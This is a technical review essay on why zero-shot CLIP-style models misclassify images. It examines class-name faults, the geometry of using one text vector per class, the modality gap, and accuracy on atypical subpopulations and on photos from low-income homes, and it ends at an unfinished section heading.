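A class name can be a poor prompt even when the label is correct. In *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's top prediction was correct for 64.2% of ImageNet images, while the correct class was in its top five for 89.4%. They examined the 12,605 images whose correct class was in the top five but not first, and found three faults in the class names, besides the known problem of images with several objects.

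- The name may omit the broader category. CLIP assigned 96% of the "tusker" images to other elephant classes, such as "Asian elephant", whose names contain the word "elephant".
- The name may be too broad. "Balloon" covers several quite different things, and CLIP took most of the images in this class, such as those of hot-air balloons, for airships. The name "hot-air balloon" often fixes the error.
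- Names may be inconsistent with each other. CLIP labelled 91% of the "screw" images "metal nail", and Ge and colleagues suggest that the word "metal" in only one of the names tips the balance.

They don't report how many of the 12,605 errors each fault explains. The tusker errors are also partly a label problem, because an Asian elephant with tusks is a tusker.

To correct the names, Ge and colleagues added broader and narrower terms from WordNet, but only for images where CLIP's answer changed when they changed the template or flipped the image. Accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.7% on those images and by 3.6 points on the whole validation set.

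A class name can also have high similarity to images unrelated to it. Of all 1,000 classes, "fig" had the highest average similarity to ImageNet's images. Ge and colleagues guess that this is because "fig" often abbreviates "figure" in captions. Another problem is that two classes can share a name. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. If both prompts use only the word "crane", the two class vectors are identical and CLIP can't distinguish the classes.

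Volkov and colleagues measured how much better class names improve accuracy. When the prompt was only the class name, replacing ImageNet's WordNet names with OpenAI's clearer list raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5%, and OpenCLIP's from about 81% to 83%. SigLIP 2 gained almost as much on the cleaner subset, from 89.2% to 91.5%, so the improvement does not come only from images with doubtful labels. OpenAI's CLIP rose from 69.8% to 77.0%, but that test added a set of templates as well as the new names.

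A prompt that scores well may still be a bad description. Only 32% of the images in the "polecat" class are correctly labeled, and Volkov and colleagues got by far the best accuracy on it, 84%, with a template about origami, although none of the images shows an origami polecat. Class names can also describe the images badly. Kisel and colleagues found only kayaks in the validation images of the "canoe" class, so "kayak" would probably be the better prompt there, despite the label.

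### Names learned from pictures

A replacement for a class name can also be learned from pictures instead of chosen by hand. In *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, Parisot, Yang and McDonagh replaced the name in "a photo of a {class}" with a learnable vector and trained it on 16 labelled pictures per class, leaving both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. They did this for half of the classes in each of 11 datasets. Average accuracy on those classes rose from 69.4% to 82.8%, cutting errors by over two fifths.

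The result is some evidence against the stronger form of the one-vector explanation, though some of the gain probably comes from learning the datasets' labelling conventions rather than from correcting bad class names.

Parisot and colleagues also checked which ordinary words the learned names resembled, using an object detector built on CLIP. The learned name for the driving dataset's "tricycle" class was closer to "rickshaw" (cosine similarity 0.67) than to "cart" (0.62), and they suspect that the labels were wrong to begin with. In another dataset, the learned name for "trousers" moved towards "pants" and the one for "postbox" towards "mailbox", as one might expect if most of the training captions were American. The rarer the class, the further its learned name tended to be from the original.

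CLIP can fail completely on classes with rare names. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) gives the example of anarsa, an Indian sweet. Its pictures had an average similarity of only 0.19 to its name, and CLIP recognised none of them. Agarwal and colleagues then learned a new vector for the word by maximising its average similarity to a few pictures, and accuracy rose to 100%.

But when malapua, another round, golden-brown sweet, also got a new vector, accuracy on anarsa fell to 30%. In the first test, malapua still had its old vector, which may have been as badly placed as anarsa's old one, so the test was too easy. Once each vector was close to its own class's pictures, the two were almost identical. LiteEmbed therefore adds two terms to the training objective. One keeps the new vector near broader concepts such as "dessert", and the other pushes it away from similar-looking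 classes along the directions that encode fine differences. With four pictures per class, LiteEmbed's accuracy averaged 35.6 points above zero-shot CLIP's across eight datasets.

### Misplaced for the whole class, or only for some members

The anarsa vector was wrong for every picture of the sweet. The within-class argument describes something else, a vector that suits the typical members of a class and misses the atypical ones. This invented example shows how far the similarity to "pear" is above or below the similarity to the closest wrong class:

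| Picture (invented values) | Vector misplaced for the whole class | Vector that fits typical members |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pear | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Halved pear | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Diced pear | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Puréed pear | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 50% |

Only the right-hand column supports the argument about variation within a class. In the left-hand column, all four images fit the class name almost equally badly, so a better name could correct them all.

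By this test, some of CLIP's worst failures are weak evidence for the within-class argument. CLIP misclassifies over 90% of the images in each of the classes "tusker" and "screw", and those images must include many ordinary elephants and screws. Shao and colleagues found ten ImageNet classes with no correct answers, so the problem there affected typical members too.

Errors are harder to explain in classes with middling accuracy. CLIP with ViT-B/16 recognises 60.5% of the trucks in VisDA-2017. It could be recognising lorries and missing pickups, or the text embedding for "truck" could be slightly too far from images of every kind of truck, so that CLIP assigns all the borderline images to other classes.

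## What the geometry of one vector per class allows and rules out

When CLIP misclassifies a picture of a truck, whatever the cause, the picture's embedding is on the wrong side of a boundary between two classes. That boundary is always flat when each class has one vector.

### The boundary between two classes

Take two classes with text vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$, and a picture with embedding $z$. CLIP prefers the first class if $z \cdot t_1$ is greater than $z \cdot t_2$, so the boundary consists of the points where the two are equal:

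$$z \cdot t_1 = z \cdot t_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z \cdot (t_1 - t_2) = 0$$

In three dimensions, this equation describes a plane through the origin, at right angles to the line from one text vector to the other. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions or more, so there it describes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. If both text vectors have length 1, the hyperplane lies halfway between them.

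Only a picture's position along the direction $t_1 - t_2$ therefore affects which of the two classes CLIP chooses. Moving the picture at right angles to this direction leaves the difference between the two scores unchanged. Photos of foxes can vary widely in pose, background and lighting, and CLIP will still tell them from wolves if that variation runs parallel to the boundary. Variation within a class causes errors only when it moves some members towards another class.

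With more than two classes, CLIP labels a picture "fox" if its embedding lies on the fox side of every boundary between "fox" and another class. This region is always convex, so if CLIP labels two pictures "fox", it gives the same label to any picture whose embedding lies on the shortest arc between theirs. One vector per class therefore can't represent a class that lies on both sides of another.

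Adding descriptions doesn't change this if the classifier averages their scores. The identity that makes 80 templates equivalent to one average vector applies to any set of texts, such as descriptions of red foxes, Arctic foxes and cubs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\cdot t_k \;=\; z\cdot\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k\right)$$

Averaging over many descriptions still gives a single vector per class, so the boundary stays flat, as Moayeri and colleagues point out. This is also true when the descriptions have unequal weights, as long as the weights are the same for every picture. The boundary can bend only if the weights depend on the picture, for example when only the description that fits it best counts.

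### Foxes and wolves on a circle

Moayeri and colleagues illustrate their argument with a drawing of foxes and wolves on a circle. To use invented angles, if the text vector for "fox" is at 0° and the one for "wolf" is at 60°, the boundary is at 30°. A picture of an Arctic fox at 38° then has a cosine similarity of cos 38° = 0.79 to "fox" and cos 22° = 0.93 to "wolf", so CLIP classifies it as a wolf.

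Now replace the "fox" vector with the average of four descriptions, three of typical foxes at 0° and one of an Arctic fox at 40°:

$$\frac{3\,(1,\,0) + (\cos 40^\circ,\ \sin 40^\circ)}{4} \approx (0.942,\ 0.161)$$

This average vector points at 9.7°. The boundary moves to about 35°, or only to 32° if the average isn't normalized to unit length. In both cases, the Arctic fox is still classified as a wolf.

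If the classifier uses the best-matching description instead, the Arctic fox has a similarity of 0.999 to "Arctic fox" and is classified correctly. But the boundary is now at 50°, halfway between "Arctic fox" and "wolf", so a pale wolf at 48° is misclassified as a fox. An extra description can raise a class's best score but never lower it, so pictures from neighbouring classes can be assigned to that class along with more of its own.

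| How the fox score is computed (invented angles) | Boundary | Arctic fox at 38° | Pale wolf at 48° |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector at 0° | 30° | wolf ✗ | wolf ✓ |
| Average of four descriptions, scaled to length 1 | 35° | wolf ✗ | wolf ✓ |
| Best match among the four | 50° | fox ✓ | fox ✗ |
| One vector at 20° | 40° | fox ✓ | wolf ✓ |

The single vector in the last row classifies everything correctly, and it's easy to get from the same descriptions. Averaging the vectors for one typical fox and one Arctic fox, then scaling the result to length 1, gives a vector at exactly 20°. The average of four failed because typical foxes outnumbered the Arctic fox three to one, and different weights would have fixed that.

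Some arrangements of images can't be classified correctly with one vector per class, whichever vectors we choose. The drawing by Moayeri and colleagues also has a red wolf, which lies closer to "fox" than to "wolf". If we put it at 22°, the animals along the arc are fox, wolf, fox, wolf, and no single boundary can separate the foxes from the wolves, though several vectors per class could.

However, a circle may make such cases look more common than they are, because the animals can differ along only one dimension. In 512 dimensions, the red wolf and the Arctic fox can differ in many other ways, such as the shape of the muzzle, and a plane tilted in one of those directions might separate all the foxes from all the wolves. Whether such a plane exists for real foxes and wolves depends on the image encoder. CLIP's accuracy in classifying them also depends on the text vectors it has.

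### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, unlike the pictures and texts on the circle, even though training pulls matching pairs together. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions on a sphere of radius 1 and found that the average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding. They named this separation the modality gap.

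Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) measured the gap between CLIP's text and image embeddings in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*. The average cosine similarity between the ten CIFAR-10 class names and ImageNet's class names, most of which are unrelated to them, was around 0.75. The similarity between a CIFAR-10 class name and a picture of that class was only around 0.25. So "airplane" is typically much closer to texts about other subjects than to photos of aeroplanes.

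According to Liang and colleagues, the gap exists before training starts. Even with random weights, an encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders have different cones. Training then maintains the gap. When they reduced a model's gap to 0.04 and then trained the model, the gap grew back to 0.75. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) disagree about the cause in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They prove that, in an idealised version of the training, the gap would close if cones were the only obstacle. They attribute the gap to image and text embeddings each occupying only some of the available dimensions.

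*BiCLIP* argues that the gap limits CLIP's ability to classify, because it squeezes the similarities into a small range where matching and non-matching pairs overlap. On a dataset of textures, the similarity distributions for the two kinds of pair overlap by 0.539 (1 would mean they are identical). But these distributions pool many pictures, and a classifier only compares scores for the same picture, so the distributions can overlap even when every answer is right. For example, if one picture scores 0.30 on the right class and 0.28 on a wrong one, and another scores 0.22 and 0.20, both are classified correctly.

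The algebra also suggests that the gap as such is fairly harmless. Write each text vector as an offset $o$ shared by all classes plus a part $u_c$ that belongs to class $c$. Then

$$z\cdot(o+u_1) - z\cdot(o+u_2) = z\cdot(u_1-u_2)$$

and the offset cancels. Rahman and Maass (2026), in *GRAFT*, describe the displacement from a class's text vector to the centre of its images in similar terms, as one part common to all classes and another that varies with the meaning of the class. Only the second part can make CLIP confuse trucks with cars.

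The cancellation is exact only if nobody rescales the vectors afterwards and the images stay where they are. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, worked out what happens when both groups move towards each other. If $g$ is the vector from the average text to the average image, and each image moves by $-\alpha g$ and each text by $+\alpha g$, the new score is

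$$(z-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g) = z\cdot t_c + \alpha\, z\cdot g - \alpha\, g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

For a given picture, the second and fourth terms are the same for every class, but the third gives an advantage to classes whose text vectors point away from $g$, whatever the picture shows. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) treats the gap as a constant vector at right angles to the directions in which embeddings vary, which would make the third term the same for every class too. In practice, the term varies enough between classes to cause errors. Sato and colleagues tested ten datasets with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, which closes the gap completely before rescaling. The classes that gained predictions were largely those the third term favours, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. At the most harmful strength, 33,804 correct answers became wrong,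 and on average two thirds of those in each dataset went to five classes.

Smaller shifts can help a little. With the best shift they found for each dataset, Liang and colleagues raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.1% to 56.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. That shift widened the gap for CIFAR-10 but narrowed it for EuroSAT. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) subtracted the average from each group of embeddings, which more than halved one measure of the gap for CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by an average of two percentage points across six models. These gains are small for such a large change in geometry, so the gap probably explains few of CLIP's errors. Other uses of the embeddings may be more sensitive to the gap, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that its effects vary by task.

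*BiCLIP* goes further than a shift by learning a matrix $W$ from labelled examples. It computes the score as $z W t_c^{\top}$, with $z$ and $t_c$ as row vectors, which is the same as keeping the image embedding $z$ unchanged and replacing $t_c$ with $t_c W^{\top}$. Each class still has one vector, and the boundaries between classes are still flat, so any improvement must come from better placement of the class vectors.

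### Whether distances between images mean anything

The argument about atypical instances assumes that an Arctic fox's embedding lies near those of wolves because the fox looks like a wolf. Several researchers doubt that distances between CLIP's image embeddings reflect visual similarity so reliably, since training compares images only with texts and never with one another. If they are right, some of the variation within a class may be an artifact of training, and classifiers that compare a picture with example pictures would be a less reliable test of the image features.

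Udandarao, Gupta and Albanie (2022), in *SuS-X*, put the argument in terms of degrees of freedom. Two pictures can be equally close to the text "a photo of a cat" and lie anywhere on a circle around it, side by side or on opposite sides. A picture with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to its text is about 75.5° away from it, so two such pictures could be up to 151° apart. Udandarao and colleagues still expected some loose indirect constraints, because pictures that match the same texts can't be entirely unrelated.

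Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCLIP*, reach a similar conclusion from the training loss. They calculated how the loss moves an image embedding at each step and found one term that pulls it towards the matching text and another that only keeps its length fixed, but none that pulls two images together.

Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence in *Cross the Gap*. They took a query picture and optimised an invented word until the text embedding of "a photo of" plus that word resembled the picture's embedding. Searching for similar pictures with this text embedding worked better than searching with the picture's own embedding. Conversely, accuracy fell when they turned zero-shot classification into a comparison within one modality. They call the problem intra-modal misalignment.

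Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reject this diagnosis. They object that the picture of the circle has only one text in it. In a plane, a picture with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a text at 0° could be at +60° or −60°. If we also know that its similarity to a text at 90° is 0.87, it must be at +60°. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ suitable texts are enough. Put their embeddings in the rows of a matrix $T$, the image embeddings in the rows of $X$, and the similarities between them in $S$. Then

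$$S = T X^{\top} \;\Rightarrow\; X^{\top} = T^{-1} S$$

and $X X^{\top}$ contains all the similarities between images. Once the similarities between images and texts are fixed, those between images have no freedom left.

This argument assumes that the image–text similarities are exact, although training only approximates the ideal values. It also requires $T$ to have an inverse, so no text vector can be a linear combination of the others. Herzog and Wang infer this from the vectors all being different, but different vectors can still lie in one plane. Yi and colleagues found that neither the image nor the text embeddings of COCO's captioned photographs fill all of CLIP's dimensions. If images vary in a direction in which texts don't, their similarities to texts can't determine their position in that direction. Herzog and Wang's second derivation, which doesn't single out $d$ texts, also needs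 embeddings that span the whole space.

Even if an inverse exists, it can amplify small errors, because CLIP's text embeddings are tightly clustered. With two text embeddings only 10° apart, an error of 0.01 in one similarity moves the calculated position of the image by almost 0.06. The algebra would also apply just as well to an untrained CLIP with random weights. It shows that the distances between images follow from the image–text similarities, but experiments are needed to show whether those distances are useful.

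Herzog and Wang's experiments are more persuasive than their algebra. They repeated a test by Mistretta and colleagues in which CLIP has to find pictures of the same animal among cats and dogs. CLIP scored 99.3 with a text query and 87.1 with a picture. The lower score is weak evidence of a fault in CLIP's image distances, because DINOv2 and DINOv3, two encoders trained on images alone, scored even lower, at 81.8 and 84.3. Similarly, SigLIP 2's training includes comparisons between images and SigLIP's doesn't, but the similarities within and between classes have almost the same distributions in both models. In both, many pictures are less similar to some members of their own class than to some members of another.

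They argue that a general-purpose model should have such variation. A photo of a dog on a beach resembles a photo of a cat on a beach in one respect and a photo of a dog indoors in another. A single query picture doesn't show which respect counts, but more examples do. On the cats and dogs, CLIP's accuracy without text rose from 84.2% with one labelled picture per class to 99.7% with 16.

To test this further, Herzog and Wang discarded the directions in which the text vectors of ImageNet's class names vary least, and compared images using the remaining half of the dimensions. For CLIP with ViT-B/32, the average retrieval score rose from 41.6 to 49.0, compared with 42.9 for the invented words of Mistretta and colleagues. The gains for SigLIP (5.6 points) and SigLIP 2 (5.8) were similar, so the method probably doesn't work by making up for a lack of image comparisons in training. It made retrieval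 worse for matching driving scenes by weather or time of day, presumably because it had discarded those details.

Magistri and colleagues also discard some directions, which they choose using the weights of CLIP's final layers, but they think this improves retrieval by repairing misalignment. The two methods improve retrieval by similar amounts, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is correct. In searches for car models with ViT-L/14, Herzog and Wang's method raises the score from about 43.5 to 57.2, and Magistri and colleagues' method raises it to 56.4. The comparisons with DINO and SigLIP 2 support Herzog and Wang's explanation, though these models also differ in their training data. Herzog and Wang say that their experiments remove the evidence for misalignment but don't prove that none exists.

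If wide variation within a class is normal and mostly unrelated to the class, then much of it runs parallel to the boundaries between classes and doesn't cause errors. Showing that a class is varied is therefore not enough to show that using one vector per class explains CLIP's errors in it.

### When one vector is enough

One vector per class is enough to tell two classes apart if some plane through the origin separates all the pictures of one class from all the pictures of the other. Unlike a supervised classifier, zero-shot CLIP can't adjust its image features to create such a plane.

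Even so, the image features often seem to separate classes better than accuracy with the text vectors indicates. Magistri and colleagues replaced each text vector with the average feature vector of that class's training images. With ViT-B/16, mean accuracy on ten datasets rose from 65.1% to 77.4%, still with one vector per class.

Some planes that would separate two classes well may be impossible to produce from text. A later paper, also called *Mind the Gap* (2025), points out that text embeddings generally don't span all the directions in which images vary, so a classifier built from text is limited to a smaller set of planes. If foxes and wolves differ mainly along a direction in which no text vector has a component, better descriptions won't separate them, but a single vector per class learned from images could.

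Such a plane has to be tested on labelled pictures that were not used to find it. Any 512 linearly independent embeddings in 512 dimensions can be split into any two groups by a plane through the origin, even if the labels "fox" and "wolf" were assigned at random. Separating the pictures used to find the plane is therefore little evidence that it will separate new ones.

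## Accuracy on typical and atypical members of the same class

VisDA-2017 has one label for all trucks, so its results can't show whether CLIP misses mainly the pickups or some trucks of every kind. Moayeri and colleagues used datasets that give each picture two labels, a class such as "pear" and an attribute such as "puréed". The attributes divide a class into subpopulations. CLIP chooses only among the class names, and the researchers then use the attributes to count its correct answers in each subpopulation.

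### Peeled pears, Arctic foxes and gibbons

One of these datasets, MIT-States, labels the state an object is in, such as peeled or deflated. Four others, known as Breeds, merge ImageNet classes into broader ones, which makes the Arctic fox a subpopulation of "fox". These are some of the results for zero-shot CLIP, in per cent:

| Class | Comparison group | Accuracy | Subpopulation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
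| Pear | Typical pears | 97.3 | Peeled | 45.2 |
| Pear | Typical pears | 97.3 | Puréed | 30.3 |
| Fox | Typical foxes | 84.5 | Arctic fox | 52.0 |
| Ape | Other apes | 93.5 | Gibbon | 14 |
| Bird | Whole class | 96.0 | King penguin | 46.0 |
| Keyboard instrument | Whole class | 75.5 | Pipe organ | 50.0 |
| Roof | Whole class | 65.7 | In a low-income country | 65.5 |
| Tool | Whole class | 30.8 | Screwdriver | 40.0 |

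The first six rows fit the within-class argument well. Their class vectors work for most members and fail for some that look different, whereas the vectors for "tusker" and "anarsa" failed for nearly the whole class.

The last two rows don't fit the pattern. CLIP recognises screwdrivers more often than tools in general, and roofs in low-income countries about as often as other roofs. Moayeri and colleagues list both, along with the penguins and pipe organs, as cases where their method of giving each class several vectors helps, so the examples are hand-picked. An attribute label also doesn't by itself make a picture atypical.

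Averages over all classes are less selective. Moayeri and colleagues took the lowest subpopulation accuracy in each class and averaged these. With ViT-B/16, this average was 40.7% on MIT-States, compared with an overall accuracy of 66.7%, and 48.4% on Breeds, compared with 78.2%. BLIP-2, an image–text model from 2023, had similar gaps. But the lowest of several noisy figures will be low even if CLIP is equally accurate on all subpopulations. If a class had ten subpopulations of 20 pictures each, and CLIP's true accuracy were 67% on every one, the lowest measured accuracy would still average roughly 50% by chance.

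The groups of pears are probably small too, with about thirty pictures each, since 14 out of 31 is 45.2% and 10 out of 33 is 30.3%. Chance can't explain a fall from 97% to 30% even in groups this small, but wrong labels could explain part of it. Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* that the pictures in MIT-States come from Bing searches with limited human checking, so some state labels are missing or inaccurate.

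Puréeing a pear also destroys most of the visual features that identify it. CLIP classified one of the pear pictures, apparently a smoothie, as moss, and a person who didn't know the label might not have thought of pears either. Peeling leaves the shape intact, so the loss of visual features is a weaker explanation for the 45.2% for peeled pears.

The errors on gibbons may be partly a naming problem. The dataset also has a "monkey" class, and people often call gibbons monkeys, presumably in captions too. When Moayeri and colleagues asked a language model to list kinds of each animal, it listed gibbons under both "ape" and "monkey".

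The Arctic fox is the cleanest case because most people would recognise it as a fox. Even here, the attribute affects the background as well as the animal, since many photos of Arctic foxes include snow.

If errors need both an unusual picture and a close rival class, they should become more common when the list contains more similar names. MIT-States offers a rough test of this. Moayeri and colleagues made two versions of the task by removing one name from every pair whose CLIP embeddings were too similar. The coarse version allows a cosine similarity of up to 0.8 between names and the fine version up to 0.9. These are the accuracies averaged over CLIP and BLIP-2, in per cent:

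| Version of MIT-States | Overall | Average of each class's worst subpopulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 78.2 | 53.8 |
| Fine | 59.1 | 29.5 |

Accuracy on the worst subpopulations falls by 24 points and overall accuracy by 19, roughly as the explanation predicts. But the fine version also has more classes, and their images may be harder to classify.

### More varied classes have lower accuracy

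Moayeri and colleagues also looked for a general relationship across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured how varied a class is by the variance of its image embeddings, meaning the average squared distance from their mean:

$$D_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{v \in V_c}\lVert v-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

Here $V_c$ holds the embeddings of the $n_c$ pictures in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ is their mean. They then calculated the correlation between this variance and accuracy for three classifiers. The first is zero-shot CLIP. The second is DINO, an image encoder trained without labels or text, with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet on top. The third is a network trained on ImageNet's labels from the start. Since the variance depends on the encoder that produces the embeddings, they measured it with each of the three encoders:

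| Encoder used to measure variance | Zero-shot CLIP | DINO with linear classifier | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.28 | −0.51 | −0.43 |
| DINO | −0.37 | −0.54 | −0.48 |
| Trained on labels | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.65 |

All nine correlations are negative, so more varied classes tend to have lower accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues say this supports the view that using one vector per class works poorly for varied classes.

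However, the correlation is weakest for zero-shot CLIP in every row. With variance measured in CLIP's own embeddings, the correlation is −0.28, so a linear relationship with variance would account for only about 8% (0.28²) of the differences in accuracy between classes. If badly placed text vectors were the main reason varied classes are hard, the correlation should be stronger for CLIP than for the other two classifiers, which learned their class vectors from labelled pictures.

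All three classifiers also have one vector per class. To show that this causes the correlation, we would need to find a weaker correlation in a classifier with many reference points per class, such as k-nearest neighbours. Label errors could also cause the correlation, because a class like "tiger cat", which contains some tigers, will have both a high variance and many apparent mistakes.

The weak correlation for CLIP is consistent with the geometry, because $D_c$ also includes variation parallel to the boundary with the nearest competing class, which doesn't move images across that boundary.

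### Whether the image embeddings contain the information

Moayeri and colleagues checked whether the image embeddings contain the necessary detail by changing only the text. For each subpopulation, they ranked its pictures and pictures from other classes by their similarity to the class name, such as "cake", and again by their similarity to the name with the attribute added, such as "molten cake".

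They scored each ranking by its average precision. To calculate it, go down the ranking and stop at every picture that belongs to the subpopulation. At each stop, note what share of the pictures so far belong to it, then average these shares. If there are three molten cakes and they come in places 1, 2 and 4, the average precision is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}\right)\approx 0.92$$

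If they come in places 2, 5 and 9, it is only about 0.41.

Adding the attribute improved the ranking for the vast majority of subpopulations, and it raised average precision for molten cakes by over 40 points. Atypical subpopulations tended to gain the most. So the image embeddings contained information that "cake" alone did not pick out.

The test is easier than classification in one respect, because the researchers supply the right attribute for the correct class and none for the others. A classifier that uses "Arctic fox" may also have to compare the picture with "Arctic wolf". The test also ranks pictures by their similarity to one text, whereas a classifier compares one picture with several texts. A picture of a molten cake can rank low for "cake" and still be classified correctly if it is more similar to "cake" than to any other class name.

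Newman and colleagues found that CLIP is much worse at recognising an object's state than at recognising the object. They took 25,735 frames from instructional videos in which objects change irreversibly, such as an apple that someone slices. For each frame, CLIP with ViT-L/14 chose among ten descriptions. It identified the object correctly 91.8% of the time, but both the object and its state only 61.4% of the time. The dataset has 44 kinds of object and 96 states, or about two states per object, so a model that recognised the object and guessed the state would score a little over 40%. When some of the wrong descriptions were close to the right one, such as "an apple that is cut" for a whole apple, CLIP's score for states fell to 40.8%.

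CLIP's embeddings probably contain enough information to tell a molten cake from things that aren't cakes, but often not enough to tell it from an ordinary cake. This matters for any remedy that relies on CLIP to recognise an object's state. On a subset that annotators had checked, SigLIP scored 79.1% for states, compared with 65.5% for CLIP.

Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's fixed image embeddings, using training sets in which Arctic foxes were under-represented. The classifier was as biased against Arctic foxes as zero-shot CLIP when Arctic foxes made up only 3% of the training pictures of foxes, and less biased when they made up more.

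They conclude that zero-shot classification may worsen the limitations of having one vector per class. But the trained classifier also has one vector per class, so the number of vectors can't explain why it does better. The improvement must come from learning a more suitable vector, or from the constant that a linear classifier adds for each class. For this subpopulation, then, the result favours the weaker reading of the claim, that CLIP's vector is in the wrong place and a single better one would remove at least part of the gap.

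### Fruit in unusual colours

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, varied colour across many classes. They started from a public dataset of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable and had ChatGPT sort the class names by colour, which produced nine colours. They combined each colour with each class to make 333 phrases, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon", then collected 20 web images for each phrase and removed irrelevant ones by hand. CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on the original dataset and 51.3% on the 6,050 images in the new test set. It often picked a class that matched the colour, and tended to classify a yellow aubergine as "lemon".

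Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but the new images differ from the old ones in other ways. Some are sketches or drawings, and others show artificially coloured fruit. A better baseline would be fruit in its normal colours, collected through the same searches. The new set already contains some images like this, such as green apples, and separate results for them would show how much of the drop is due to the change of source. Because the 51.3% accuracy includes these ordinary images, accuracy on the unusual colours alone may be lower.

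The experiment doesn't show whether text or image embeddings cause the errors. If the image encoder gives colour a lot of weight, the embedding of a yellow aubergine may lie among those of lemons, and changing the text vector for "aubergine" to fix this could make CLIP misclassify some real lemons. Gare and colleagues tried better texts, with attributes chosen to suit the pictures. These raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the standard images and 3.8 points on the new ones, so they didn't help with unusual colours in particular.

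Gare and colleagues' recent experiment used only an old model, CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. That encoder gets 55.3% on ImageNet with class names alone, well below the 64.1% that Shao and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16.

### Photographs from richer and poorer homes

Dollar Street is a collection of about 38,000 photos of household objects from 54 countries, with the income of each household. GeoDE also contains photos of objects from different parts of the world, but without incomes. Moayeri and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

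| Dataset and model | Overall | Worst region | Worst income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 51.5 | 42.4 | 34.8 |
| Dollar Street, BLIP-2 | 50.9 | 39.8 | 31.9 |
| GeoDE, CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 90.2 | 86.6 | – |
| GeoDE, BLIP-2 | 90.5 | 88.0 | – |

These subpopulations are large and nobody chose them by appearance, so they are a useful complement to the pear and fox examples. The drawback is that income affects almost everything in a photo, including the object, the room and the light.

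Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, tried to separate these influences. For about 14,000 Dollar Street photos, annotators compared each one with three typical pictures of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour and background. (The typical pictures were the ones that a standard classifier had recognised with the most confidence, so "typical" here partly means "easy for a neural network".) Gustafson and colleagues then calculated an error ratio for each factor $f$:

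$$\frac{P(f \mid \text{error}) - P(f)}{P(f)}$$

If annotators marked a factor on 5% of all photos but on 10% of the misclassified ones, its error ratio is 1. The factors most closely tied to the lower accuracy on photos from low-income homes were texture, occlusion (something hides part of the object) and dark lighting. Annotators marked texture as unusual in 10.2% of these photos and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

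Accuracy drops about three times as much in the quarter of classes whose appearance differs most between income groups as in the quarter whose appearance differs least. Roofs, for example, vary a lot between rich and poor homes, while pens hardly vary. This result directly supports the argument about variation within a class.

Occlusion and darkness remove information from the picture, and no class vector can restore it. Some changes of this kind lower accuracy on every class. *Concept Regions Matter* tested CLIP on sets of pictures, each set varying in one respect, and compared its accuracy on each class with the original ImageNet result.

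*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that accuracy drops by roughly 25% or more for every class in the set where scale varies, while the effect of the other changes differs greatly from class to class. A drop across all classes is more likely to come from the image encoder than from the position of any one text vector.

Dollar Street's labels are also noisy. The households supplied them, and Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed 18.1%. A second group of annotators from six countries checked the disputed photos and rejected the label a little under half the time, which would leave around 9% of all the labels in doubt. Annotators from the photo's own region disagreed with the labels about as often as others, so regional differences in what people call things are probably not the main cause.

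Conventional classifiers, which don't use text vectors, also show the income gap. Gustafson and colleagues measured a 25.7% drop in CLIP's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the first five answers) from high-income to low-income homes, and most of the conventional classifiers they tested had comparable drops. Moayeri and colleagues cite a finding by Megan Richards and colleagues that the gaps are larger for zero-shot models, so text vectors may still add to the problem.

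Newer models have the same gap. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image encoder trained without text, reports 69.6% for low-income homes and 90.9% for high-income ones. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports zero-shot results on Dollar Street for models of many sizes. The smallest has an overall accuracy of 50.5%, with a difference of 33.3 points between the best and worst income groups. The largest has an overall accuracy of 57.2%, with a difference of 28.3 points. On GeoDE, the same two models reach 90.6% and 95.7%. Compared with SigLIP models of the same size and image resolution, SigLIP 2 narrows the income gap by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. *STAMP* (2026) finds that better models improve on photos from all income groups but gain more percentage points on those from richer homes.

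## Text vectors compared with example images and multimodal language models

### How many example pictures the text is worth

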